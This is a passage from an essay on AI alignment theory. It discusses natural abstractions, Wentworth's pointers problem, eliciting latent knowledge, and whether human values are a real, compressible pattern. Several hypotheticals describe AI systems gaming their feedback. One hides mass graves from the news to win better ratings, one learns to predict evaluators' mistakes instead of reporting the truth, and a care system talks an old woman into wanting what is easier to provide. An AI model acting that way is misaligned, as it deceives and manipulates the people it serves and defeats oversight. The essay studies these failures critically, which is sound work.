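A defender of natural abstractions replied in the comments that minds need much the same environment to converge on the same concepts, but don't need the same senses or goals if they are capable enough. Humans can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, yet they came to need concepts of both as their abilities grew. The hypothesis is about minds with general-purpose abilities, which a program that only plays one grid game does not need. The defender said it would count against the hypothesis if general-purpose minds shared an environment and still failed to converge. The defender also expected the natural abstractions in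 any environment to form a discrete set, with weaker minds using only some of them. That contradicts Steiner's suggestion that concepts of human values may shade into each other, so evidence about how AI systems represent people could in principle favour one side.

Even if capable minds share most concepts, values may be an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, raised this possibility in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth had guessed that they disagreed mainly about whether AI systems would think in anything like human concepts. He gave Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right about this, and thought that a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable if he was.

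Yudkowsky himself treated the difference between human and AI concepts more as a matter of degree. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and much larger ones in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand". He argued that easiness is not a property of the environment, and that a machine with nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He called human values "heavily reflective". One reply in the thread gave "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective.

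Other commenters answered that a machine can learn about a reflective concept from outside, as a set of facts about the people who use it. An AI that has to predict humans can do so efficiently by treating them as pursuing goals, so it will probably represent those goals somewhere. This seems right but incomplete. A man born without a sense of smell can learn which bins his neighbours will complain about, and he is then thinking about the same smells as they are. But he has to learn about them less directly, and he is more likely to be wrong about a new kind of rubbish. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI would be in a similar position with human values. It could represent them, but by DragonGod's standard they would be among the less natural concepts for it.

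Worked examples might show how serious this is, but there are few suitable ones. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* argued that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discuss concepts like friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are often the subject of arguments about alignment. The post proposed test cases for the mathematics of natural latents, starting with balls and oranges and ending with monogamy and consciousness.

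One commenter wanted to add honesty, and wondered whether a person who sets a trap for ants is being dishonest with them. Another pointed out that the word "honesty" implies approval. People hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest, perhaps partly because they think it is justified. If so, an ambush is a different kind of borderline case from a log, which has some of the features of a tree and lacks others. Two people could agree about every feature of an ambush and still disagree about whether it is dishonest, and more examples of ambushes would not settle the disagreement.

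Premise 2 therefore holds as a claim about what is possible. A person's values could have blurred edges and others could still refer to them precisely. Wentworth's stronger claim, that people already mean something natural and precise by "human values", requires one candidate meaning to stand out from its neighbours, and the tree example only weakly supports this. A forester and a botanist who disagree about "tree" can each say which features they had in mind and carry on, but before a machine acts on somebody's values, someone has to specify which candidate it should use.

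## From flowers to values: caring about things one cannot see

A mother whose son lives in another city can't see whether he is happy. She infers it from phone calls and photographs, and she could be wrong for years. In November 2020, four months after his exchange with Shah, Wentworth published *The Pointers Problem*, where he called this kind of difficulty the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He thought the hard part was less the values themselves than saying what they refer to outside a person's head.

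### What a person's values depend on

Wentworth uses an idealised agent as a stand-in for a person. Its world-model is a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and it chooses the action *a* that maximises

*E*[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)],

the utility it expects if it does *a*. The commuter choosing between a bus and a train made a simple calculation of this kind. Here *X* stands for all the variables in the world-model, and most of them are latent. Even a tree is latent in this sense, since the eyes receive only light and the mind infers the tree. The agent's utility therefore depends mostly on latent variables.

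A system that optimises human values may never find out how well things went. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gave the example of paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would mind if the engraver left our names off, even though we might never know.

The agent also doesn't have to think about everything it values. Suppose its utility is a sum with one term for each person alive, *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + *f*(*X*₃) and so on. If a choice affects only the third person, the agent can compare *f*(*X*₃) under each option and ignore the other terms, which don't change. A man in Leeds might value the happiness of a woman in Mumbai without ever estimating it or even knowing that she exists. Nothing he does has a predictable effect on her, so an AI that inferred his values from his behaviour would find no sign that he cares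 about her.

A person's values seem to depend on the actual state of things that they can describe only in terms of their own model of the world. The inputs to those values can't be a full physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs can't be the person's beliefs either. A mother who wants her son to be happy would not get what she wants from convincing forged letters saying that he is.

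### Rating pictures of the world

An AI that optimises someone's beliefs instead of what they care about can go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is going on in a country that gets little press. If one picture in a thousand shows any sign of the genocide, he has a 98% chance of seeing no sign in 20 pictures, so he will probably rank this world as high as an otherwise identical world without it. Occasionally he sees a mass grave, most likely in a picture of a news broadcast, and ranks that world low. The AI may learn from this that he objects to mass graves on the news, and could then satisfy him by keeping them off the news.

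The AI could instead describe the actions open to it and ask him to rank them. Wentworth argues that this works only if the person can foresee each action's effects, understands the world accurately, and has the concepts needed to understand the action at all. A medieval farmer asked to approve a genetically engineered wheat would probably meet none of these conditions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about systems that answer questions. In one example, engineers train a program to judge whether code is correct, and every label they give it in training is right. Later the program meets code with faults too subtle for the engineers to spot. A program that had learned to report its own best guess would answer differently here from one that had learned to predict the engineers' labels, though both would have scored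 equally well in training. The theorem concerns training methods that do not favour one top-scoring system over another. Such a method may produce the system that predicts its evaluators, even if they made no mistakes in training, provided that they would make some elsewhere. If they do make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every top-scoring system predicts the evaluators.

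A method could still succeed if it favoured honest systems for some other reason, or if researchers rewarded a system for what they found inside it as well as for its answers. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the machine have the same variables in their models, which may make the problem easier than it really is. They point out that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the machine's model.

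### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of something with no counterpart. A person might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are. He asks what an AI should do for this person if ghosts don't exist.

Suppose the people of a village want their ancestors' ghosts to be content, and believe that discontented ghosts cause fevers. An AI that adopts the villagers' model can work out what would content a ghost, but it will treat a fever with offerings of rice when the patient needs antibiotics. An AI with a modern model will treat the fever properly, but it has no variable for the contentment of ghosts, so it lacks one of the inputs to the villagers' utility function. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. Designers can improve the machine's model, but they can't choose the human's. He compares the machine's position to learning to imitate a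 text-search program without access to text.

The pointers problem is to say what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to, in the world or in another mind's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes a latent variable doesn't correspond to anything.

An AI may still have work to do even if there are no ghosts to make happy, as Abram Demski argued in January 2021 in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*. Demski, whose earlier posts had given Wentworth the name for the problem, changed the example so that ghosts are a person's reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she might keep these values and drop the explanation. She might drop everything that ghosts had justified and keep only such things as dancing and physical pleasure. Or she might go through her values one at a time, asking which she would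 have come to hold anyway. An AI might be able to predict which she would do, but she may not trust her own first reaction and may want to think hard before anyone acts on it. Demski sees this need for philosophical help as the essence of what he calls ontology mismatch, where two minds disagree about what sorts of thing exist.

One commenter found the example contrived, since most of what leads people to protect their families has nothing to do with ghosts. Another objected to the idea that the AI has an exact set of values to recover. A man who burns incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because he likes the smell, and even he may not know how much each reason matters. That commenter thought such ambiguity was normal.

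Demski's other example, depression, involves no superstition. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think instead that the symptoms reinforce each other, as when poor sleep makes someone too tired to see friends. With five symptoms, a model that connects every pair needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs only five. A brain might posit the hidden cause because that model is simpler, and the person might then come to care about that cause. Suppose people can think about depression only as a hidden cause, and they build an AI whose better model contains the symptoms and the links between them but no hidden cause. The AI should not try to convince them that it has cured depression, and it would do worse if it went back to their cruder model.

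Wentworth suggested translating as faithfully as possible between the two models. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists, and wanted an AI that would fail gracefully when there isn't one, rather than act on the least bad translation. He preferred to start from the position of the person receiving help. A patient may believe that a distinguished psychiatrist can judge how depressed she is better than she can. Similarly, people could ask for an AI whose estimates, as far as they can tell, track the truth about the things they care about. Estimates that merely agree with theirs would not be enough, because the AI could get that agreement by fooling them.

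Wentworth agreed in the comments that something like this is needed at some level. It seems to work well for depression, where the patient already half expects experts to revise her understanding of it. It works less well for the village, because people who are certain that ghosts exist would probably trust whichever machine seemed best at detecting them.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that Peter de Blanc had already described a closely related problem, the "ontological crisis", in which a single agent replaces its own world-model and must work out what its old goals now mean. The reviewer also thought that Wentworth had neglected the fact that people learn. Because their models change, their values must somehow already apply to many models they might come to hold. The reviewer proposed a rough picture that contains the things that matter, with a rule for interpreting each detailed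 theory in terms of it. For instance, "the well is full" makes sense in both Aristotle's physics and modern chemistry, while "the ghosts are content" has no obvious interpretation in either.

### Later versions of the problem

In January 2025 Wentworth restated the problem in more general terms. A farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If hen A pecks hen B, B pecks C, and C pecks A, there is no order and no hen can be third. The goal makes sense because hens do form a nearly linear order, but people had to learn that by observing hens. Wentworth argued that stating a goal precisely is mostly a matter of stating the patterns that must exist for it to make sense. If the pattern is missing, the farmer can try to create it or return to his reason for wanting the hen to be third. The villagers could likewise ask what they had hoped to gain by pleasing the ghosts.

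The phrase "human values" needs a pattern too, and Wentworth now said that it means what he intends only if a whole model of human cognition is roughly right. He thought his own model probably was, but that researchers should in principle be able to test it. This was more cautious than his remark to Shah in 2020, as he now treated Premise 1, that there is a fact about what a brain wants, as a hypothesis.

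The problem was still open in August 2026, when Gunnar Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* matched research programmes to unsolved problems. The overview listed the pointers problem under "value learning" and treated whom values apply to as a separate problem, "value referents". For example, someone who cares about people might have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts. In the first version, Zarncke found little work on value referents, or on whether an agent keeps its goals and still applies them to the same beings after it rebuilds its world-model. Zarncke warned that differences in terminology or classification mistakes might explain these gaps, and revised the overview later that month.

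### Water, jade and phlogiston

Philosophers of language have asked a similar question about how a word can keep its meaning when people's theories about the thing change. On an older view, a word picks out whatever fits the description that speakers have in mind. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words instead pick out whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people first applied them to, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. People in 1700 thought that water was an element, but they were talking about H₂O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. He argued that a visitor from Earth in 1750 who called it "water" would have been wrong, although no one at the time could have shown it.

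Other words have failed to pick out a single kind of thing. In the nineteenth century, "jade" turned out to cover two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look alike and suit the same kinds of carving but have different compositions. "Phlogiston", which chemists used for a substance supposedly released in burning, refers to nothing, since burning materials combine with oxygen instead.

Careful inference can lead to something that does not exist. Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Friedl and colleagues use this as an example of a latent variable that became observable, and note that Galle corrected the predicted position by one degree. Le Verrier later applied similar reasoning to Mercury and inferred a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it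 for decades, but it does not exist.

If "human values" works like "water", premise 2 is plausible. A woman could refer to what she wants even with a poor theory of it, and Wentworth's divide would have a definite place even though nobody could yet describe it. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorems offer some support for this, because they apply to an old theory and its successor as well as to two minds. A natural latent in the old theory can be recovered from the new one, however much the theories differ about the rest of the world.

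This bears on the objection in Bostock's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) that the theorems will not apply to a superintelligent AI because it will predict the world better than people do. But the predictions have to match only for the relevant parts of the world. People may already predict many things about as well as anything could, such as that a hungry baby will cry, but unfortunately they most need a machine's help where they predict badly.

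If "human values" is more like "jade", the samples have more than one nature. A smoker craves a cigarette and also wants to quit, and "what he wants" might cover both a state that drives his behaviour and a different one that he endorses. There would then be more than one divide. An AI that kept his cupboard stocked with cigarettes would serve the first state but not the second, and somebody would have to decide which mattered, because no discovery about him would settle it. Some useful words group things only by what people use them for. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suspected that "chair" is one, since stools, recliners and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on each.

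If human values, like phlogiston, do not exist, there is no divide between systems that optimise them and systems that do not, because no system can be aimed at something that does not exist. Some talk about wants could still refer to something real. Joseph Priestley called a gas he had made "dephlogisticated air", and the philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that Priestley was sometimes referring to oxygen when he used this phrase, since oxygen was what he had made and breathed. "She wants some tea" could similarly describe something real even if no single thing called her values lies behind it. An AI could still fetch the tea, and some AIs could be better at such tasks than others, but they would differ only in degree.

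Human values seem least like phlogiston, given how well people predict each other by asking what they want. The evidence so far suggests that values are more like jade than water, at least slightly. Choices, feelings and considered judgements usually agree, but they conflict in cases as ordinary as smoking, and nobody has found a common nature behind them as chemists did for samples of water. Putnam's account also relies on speakers' willingness to let experts tell them what is really water, whereas a man whose neuroscientist told him that he really wants to leave his family might conclude that the neuroscientist was measuring the wrong thing.

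### A pointer and a copy

A chemist in 1700 who wrongly believed that water was an element could still run experiments on it and change his mind. A pointer, in the sense used here, lets a machine correct itself in the same way, because the machine keeps tracking the referent and revising its picture of it. A copy doesn't allow this, because it fixes the picture when it is made.

Wentworth relied on this difference in the July 2020 thread. He said that a perfectly aligned AI would have an imperfect model of human values at any given time, but its procedure for updating that model would be aligned, moving the model towards the real pattern, if there is one.

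Suppose two households are identical except for the home-care system that looks after an old woman called Ruth. Her daughter has told both systems that Ruth likes quiet afternoons, so both assign this a 90% probability and send visitors away after lunch. The daughter is wrong, and Ruth is lonely. One day Ruth props the front door open after lunch, and the next day she does it again. Suppose she would do this on 70% of days if she wanted company and on 20% if she wanted quiet. The odds that she wants quiet fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1 after the first day, and to about 0.73 to 1 after the second. Both systems now assign a 58% probability to her preferring company.

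For the first system, "quiet afternoons" was only an estimate of what Ruth wants, so it starts letting visitors in, provided that wrongly admitting them is as bad as wrongly keeping them out. The second system has quiet afternoons as its goal, so it uses the same discovery to predict that she will try to invite people round, and it closes the door. On the first day, nobody could have told the systems apart by their behaviour or the accuracy of their beliefs about Ruth. This is the best case for a difference of kind, because systems with the same error can have different goals.

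But a pointer has to point at the right thing. If the first system had treated the daughter's approval as the truth about Ruth, it would have corrected itself towards the daughter's opinion, much like the program that learned to predict its engineers. A system could also understand Ruth perfectly and still not care about what she wants, like the burglar who knew what a family treasured. Wentworth told a commenter that the pointers problem is to specify what we mean well enough that a machine *could* act on it. Getting the machine to follow the specification is a separate task.

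Pointers also bring a danger that copies avoid. A system that aims at whatever Ruth wants has a reason to talk her into wanting quiet afternoons if those are easier to provide. The system with the fixed goal gains nothing by changing her mind, though it may have other reasons to deceive her. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, where "wireheading" means getting a reward by tampering with whatever measures it. One possible remedy is for the system to serve the wants Ruth has now, or had a moment ago, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Its aims would still shift whenever hers did, so it might undo on Thursday what it had arranged on Monday. Demski thinks this may be the best available remedy, because nothing can be fully aligned with a person who is not fully aligned with herself.

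Training might also produce a copy when the designers want a pointer. Alignment researchers have discussed the possibility that an AI trained to pursue whatever people want would instead end up with its own fixed balance of joy, beauty, autonomy and a couple of hundred other goods. Training may favour the pointer because it is simpler to describe. But a system probably learns what suffering and beauty are before it learns much about human desires, and its goals may be fixed by then. Bostock argues that current language models do learn values through a pointer, but that the pointer leads to a character modelled on a type of human. No superintelligent version of that character exists for the model to learn from, so further training would have to extend the character by some process unlike human growth. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example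 to follow either.

The two systems in Ruth's houses were chosen as clear cases. A real system might keep revising its view of how she wants to spend her afternoons but treat her diet as permanently settled because someone had entered it as a rule. It would have a pointer to some of what she wants and a copy of the rest, and premise 3 does not cover such a system.

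## What it means for a brain to want something

Wentworth's first premise is that there is a fact about what a human brain wants. This is hard to test while people use "human values" to mean different things. In *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, Nina Panickssery argued that the phrase lets writers assume claims they ought to defend, such as that most people already value the same things, or that they would agree given enough time and information. She prefers "someone's preferences", or "moral goodness" if that is what the writer means.

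Wentworth replied in November 2025 that the ambiguity was useful. Newcomers to AI alignment tend to argue about which values a machine should have, but he thinks nearly the whole problem is understanding how minds work and how to aim one at anything at all. A vague phrase lets them fill in whatever they like and move on. He also uses the phrase as a placeholder for something in people that he cannot yet describe and that differs from preferences, goals and morality.

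Panickssery accepted deliberate vagueness as a strategy, but pointed out that readers would not know it was deliberate. Blurring these notions can also affect how people build AI systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly. The people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, considered whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI then combined their feedback into a single reward signal, which could not show whether a rating reflected a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

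Using "human values" as a placeholder is compatible with Wentworth's 2020 claim that the notion is precise. A placeholder can turn out to refer to something fairly definite, as "gene" did after Wilhelm Johannsen coined it in 1909 as a deliberately noncommittal word for whatever passes traits on. The other use fits the claim less well, because Wentworth had said that people in general mean the same natural and precise thing, and newcomers do not if each fills in something different. There may also be nothing suitable for the placeholder to refer to. In *Who Cares About Values?*, Rousse (2025) calls "human values" an inadequate abstraction and offers "care" as an alternative.

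### Choices, statements and pleasures

Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* lists several kinds of fact that could make it true that a person wants something: dispositions to choose, attitudes such as desires, the brain's estimates of value, and the innate reactions from which the brain learns those estimates.

Choices are the easiest to record, but they can misrepresent what someone wants. Sotala describes a test in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who relied on their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

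Choices also fail to reveal many of a person's values, such as the Leeds man's concern for a stranger in Mumbai. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. For example, someone who knows that a woman loves her sister can guess how she would feel if the hospital treating her sister closed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether even a complete set of preferences would adequately represent a person's values, partly because some things people value may not be comparable on a single scale.

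People's statements have a different weakness because people are often wrong about themselves. A man may say for years that he wants to be a barrister, then find within a month of becoming one that he hates it. In laboratory studies, people's answers also change with the wording of the question.

Wanting something is different from enjoying it. Sotala cites research showing that separate brain processes produce "wanting" and "liking", and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. For example, someone can feel a strong urge to keep scrolling through a phone while hardly enjoying it.

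Another possibility is that a person's most fundamental values are in the reward function, the rule by which a brain treats some things as good or bad before it has learned anything about them. The person's other values would derive from it. Butlin counts food as good and injury as bad under this rule, and regards ice cream, books and particular friendships as things people must learn to value. But scientists widely accept that humans have several systems for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, no single one is the person's. If this way of modelling people is wrong, they may not have a reward function.

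That leaves the learned drives themselves. Sotala suggests that people come to value certain concepts for their own sake because those concepts cover situations that rewarded them in the past. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly relates a brain that learns from reward to the more familiar idea of an agent with desires. On this view, a father's love of fishing is a real feature of his brain, wherever it came from. But brains learn compulsions too, so a defender of premise 1 still needs a way to tell which of the father's learned drives are his values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that we get an incomplete account of values if we identify them with the brain's estimates of how rewarding actions and outcomes are.

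### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell gave an answer in two posts in 2024. The first, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, describes a person's values as a structure inside the mind. Choices, statements and momentary pleasure are only proxies for that structure, and sometimes misrepresent it.

Wentworth and Lorell start from the way people talk. The disappointed barrister says "I *thought* I wanted this", as if he had held a false belief about his values. This raises the old puzzle of what could count as evidence about one's values, since it does not seem possible to infer how the world ought to be from facts about how it is. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats its reward signals as this evidence and reasons from them much as it reasons about anything else.

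In their example, a man tries a Mexican dish called escamoles, enjoys it, and concludes that he values it. He then learns that it is made of ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how much he values it. When he hears that the dish is very healthy, he raises his estimate without any new reward, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that his disgust probably comes from an inborn aversion to eating insects and is weak evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

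Some invented numbers show why this last step is reasonable. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the dish suits his values and that it doesn't. Without an inborn aversion, he might have a 95% chance of feeling disgust at a dish that didn't suit him and a 10% chance at one that did. Disgust would then raise the probability that the dish didn't suit him from 50% to about 90%. With the aversion, he might have a 90% chance of feeling disgust even at a dish that did suit him, so disgust would raise that probability only to about 51%.

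### The squirgle and Harry Potter

If people have beliefs about their values, those beliefs should be about something. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a strange object, which they call a squirgle. The video was generated by a program, and the squirgle exists only in the video. Even so, a viewer can recognise the squirgle when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch. Harry Potter doesn't exist either, but a reader who thinks of the many books and films about him as showing the same boy will predict their contents much better than a reader who doesn't.

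Wentworth and Lorell claim that values are fictional in this sense. The reward signals are like the television screen, and a person's values are like the squirgle. Values are "a thing" exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes many of the signals. Dennett uses a similar test for real patterns, which is whether a description is shorter than the raw data.

This differs from the 2020 flower example, in which the flower was out in the garden. One commenter thought that the word "real" in the title suggested something in the physical world, whereas the post argued only that values are useful for predicting one's own sensations. A reply compared values to temperature. In a simple model of a gas, temperature determines the spread of the particles' speeds, and even someone who knew every speed would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature. Yet people find the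 concept extremely useful. If values are like this, there can be a fact about what a woman wants even though no part of her brain is the want.

Another commenter said that every fictional character has an author and asked who the author was here. If evolution wrote the human brain, a person's real values might be whatever evolution "intended". The reply was that the Harry Potter in J. K. Rowling's head may differ from the one in her books, and that "human values" refers to the character in the books. A father loves his child, even if evolution may have shaped that love because it spreads genes.

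The comparison with a screen also helps to separate a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. A change in values is like the squirgle turning into a different squirgle, while a change in beliefs is like a viewer noticing a feathery patch that was there all along. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as changes in values, because they alter the reward signals themselves over a long period. A man who thinks he wants power, but then feels unexpectedly squeamish about trampling on a colleague to get it, has probably learned something about values he already had.

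Signals can also be misleading. If half the screen suddenly goes blue, the viewer will blame the television, because televisions often fail in this way and squirgles have never done anything like it. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell say that a person who feels a drug rush and knows what drugs do will conclude that the drug is interfering with the signals, not that their values have changed.

### A compression test

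Wentworth and Lorell concede that all this depends on the empirical claim that one consistent valuation compresses a person's reward signals well. If it does not, they write, a sceptic who denies that the person's values are a real thing "would be entirely correct".

Suppose a device could record 1,000 times in a year whether a woman's brain had responded to something with reward, and that half the readings were "yes". With no model of her, each reading takes one bit to write down. Now suppose that someone can state a single valuation in 100 bits, perhaps one that ranks her family, her garden and quiet evenings highly, and that it predicts 90% of the readings. The corrections then cost

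1,000 × (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 469 bits,

for a total of 569. Two valuations, one for the first part of the year and one for the rest, would take 200 bits to state.

| Description of the readings | Accuracy | Bits to state it | Bits for corrections | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No valuation | – | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One valuation | 90% | 100 | 469 | 569 |
| Two valuations | 95% | 200 | 286 | 486 |
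| Two valuations | 92% | 200 | 402 | 602 |

The two valuations give the better account if their accuracy is above about 93%. At 95%, then, her values changed during the year. At 92%, the better account is that her values stayed the same and the signals were noisy. If the best single valuation predicted fewer than about 68% of the readings, stating it would add more to the description than it saved. If no other valuation did better, the sceptic would be right about her.

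Nobody has such a record. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings as an unsolved challenge. Wentworth and Lorell's claim is therefore largely untested, though people predict each other's likes and dislikes well enough that some compression is likely.

The test also makes premise 1 a matter of degree, whereas Wentworth's original argument assumed that there either is or isn't a fact about what a brain wants. A woman whose best valuation predicts 75% of her readings needs 911 bits in total, so by this standard her values are "a thing" to a much smaller extent than those of the woman at 569 bits. A faint pattern can still be exact, so this need not make the target vague. But some people might have values for a machine to aim at while others hardly have any.

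Wanting something must involve more than compression. A smoke alarm's beeps compress very well because they nearly always follow smoke, but the alarm doesn't want anything. Wentworth and Lorell's account also involves estimates of value, which a smoke alarm doesn't make. When one commenter described values as explanations that people invent for their behaviour after the fact, someone replied that in this account values summarise rewards, and people use their estimates of those values to decide what to do.

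### Rats, drugs and the self

Rats normally dislike very salty food but start to want it when deprived of salt. One commenter thought Wentworth and Lorell would have to say the rats' values had changed, which would equate value with reward. The commenter found it more insightful to say the rats always value homeostasis, meaning a stable internal state.

The compression test handles this quite well. As someone replied in the thread, the rats' values stayed the same if a single rule such as "salt is good when the body lacks it" describes the signals more briefly than two separate valuations. But in a study that Sotala cites, salt-deprived rats wanted salt *before* they had tasted it in that state, so they had no reward signal yet from which to learn that it had become good. A person might have worked this out, as the man did with escamoles when he heard that they were healthy, but rats probably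 have an inborn mechanism that produces the want directly. Reward may therefore not be the only way a brain comes to want things.

A different commenter imagined a person whose brain stops producing reward signals, and who receives a device for programming new ones. The person would probably restore something like the old signals, which suggests that values do not depend on the signals alone. The reply compared the brain to a messaging company that loses its main database and refills it from temporary copies. The database is still the authoritative record in normal operation, even though it was restored from the copies. The comparison seems fair, but it still implies that a person's values can outlast the signals, at least for a time.

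Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, made the most serious objection in the comments. In his account, a thing can seem good to a person while the thought of *themselves pursuing it* seems bad, so they experience the pull towards it as an intrusive urge. If the thought of pursuing it also seems good, they say "I want this" and treat the desire as their own.

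Byrnes applied this to the drug rush. Some users say the drug is hijacking their reward system, but others say they love it. He thinks the difference lies in how they feel about seeing themselves as someone who takes the drug, which may depend on what other people think of taking it. In his other example, an allergy pill makes someone sleepy, and at first they resent the drowsiness as an effect of the pill. Later in the evening they may say "I'm just tired" and give up on their work, so the same signal now counts as what they want.

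A reply argued that the account already allows for this, since a drug and the thought of oneself taking it can produce different rewards and so reveal different parts of a person's values. That explains how one person can have both feelings, but it does not show which signals are faulty. Suppose that 200 of a man's 1,000 readings come from heroin, and all 200 are "yes". A description that includes heroin among his values needs a rule that heroin produces a "yes". A description that treats heroin as a fault needs the same rule under another name, so the two descriptions are about equally long. Wentworth and Lorell can answer that drugs are a familiar way for reward signals to go wrong. But sugar also produces reward in almost everyone, and few people would call liking cake a fault in the signals. Something besides compression has to distinguish heroin from sugar. If it is the person's own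 endorsement, then the facts that determine someone's values include which desires that person endorses.

In November 2025 Wentworth wrote that he found Byrnes's arguments "pretty compelling" and that his own account was not fully right yet.

### What people want and what others call good

*Human Values ≠ Goodness*, which Wentworth published the same month, suggests a simpler test of what you value, which is to imagine something and notice whether it feels "yummy", meaning that you long for it. His examples include a night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. Goodness, by contrast, consists of the messages people spread about what others should value. Children learn from parents, teachers and films that it is good to share toys and bad to steal or pick their noses. Some of these rules help everyone, while others seem designed mainly to make children easier to manage.

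Wentworth thinks that people suffer when they confuse the two. A gay man in a disapproving society usually can't stop being attracted to men, but he may come to feel ashamed of it. Wentworth does not recommend ignoring goodness altogether, and describes a man called Albert who does so and loses his friends, his money or his freedom. A follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, compares goodness to a religion. Wentworth argues that people can keep the useful parts of goodness without accepting all of it, just as they can keep laws against murder without accepting everything in the Bible. A commenter on the follow-up doubted that anyone could pick out the useful parts so easily.

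He left premise 1 open in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, where he wrote that nobody really knows what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all".

Byrnes replied that the contrast between values and goodness leaves out norms that people have made their own. A twelve-year-old girl may roll her eyes when her parents praise kindness, and may like to arrange her pillows in a way nobody taught her. But she may also be very enthusiastic about a style of clothing she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities. Wentworth answered that she values the style if it excites her in its own right, wherever it came from. If what she really longs for is to be liked, then she values being liked. On his account, upbringing and persuasion can therefore change what people value, not merely what they say.

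Another commenter wrote that "help sick friends" was one of their considered values, although the thought of buying groceries for a sick friend and dropping them off felt annoying and not yummy at all. Wentworth might say that the commenter longs for the friend's recovery, not for the errand. But a person might help out of duty, without any longing, and most people would still call helping one of that person's values. Wentworth's test seems to be a better guide to desires than to values, and Byrnes thought Wentworth should have used the word "desires".

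Addiction is also a problem for the test. A heroin addict may long for heroin more than for anything else, while everyone around him disapproves. As one commenter noted, his position then looks just like that of the gay man, who also faces disapproval for what he longs for. Yet most people would say that the addict should resist his longing and that the gay man should not have to. Wentworth thinks heroin can *overwrite* a person's values. On that view, people have reason to avoid heroin beforehand, but once it has overwritten their values, they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to go back to the old ones. This differs from the account he gave with Lorell, in which the rush was a fault in the signals and the underlying values did not change.

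One commenter asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist has practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. But if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, he said, then by their own values they *should* torture lots of them. If he is right, an AI perfectly aimed at what the sadist wants could find him animals to torture and still be on the correct side of the divide for him.

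## The objection that values are underspecified

Some critics of premise 1 hold that values are underspecified, meaning that all the relevant facts about a person can fit incompatible sets of values equally well. For example, someone could know all about an addict's cravings, regrets and choices and still not know which of them to count as his values. These critics think there may be no further fact that would settle the question.

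Underspecification is different from not knowing what someone wants. If a novelist never decided whether her heroine marries, readers can't find out by searching the novelist's papers. If a woman's values are definite, premise 1 survives, even if they are hard to learn. But if they are unsettled, as the heroine's marriage is, "aimed at her values" describes several possible targets, and Wentworth's divide falls in a different place for each of them.

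### A dieter and a cake

The best-known mathematical version of the objection is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers a reward function. Here the reward function is a table that scores every action in every situation by how well it serves the person's wants, not the brain's innate rule for what is good or bad. People often fail to do what would serve their wants, so the machine also needs a model of their planner, the rule by which they turn wants into actions. The planner includes all their skill, bias and weakness of will.

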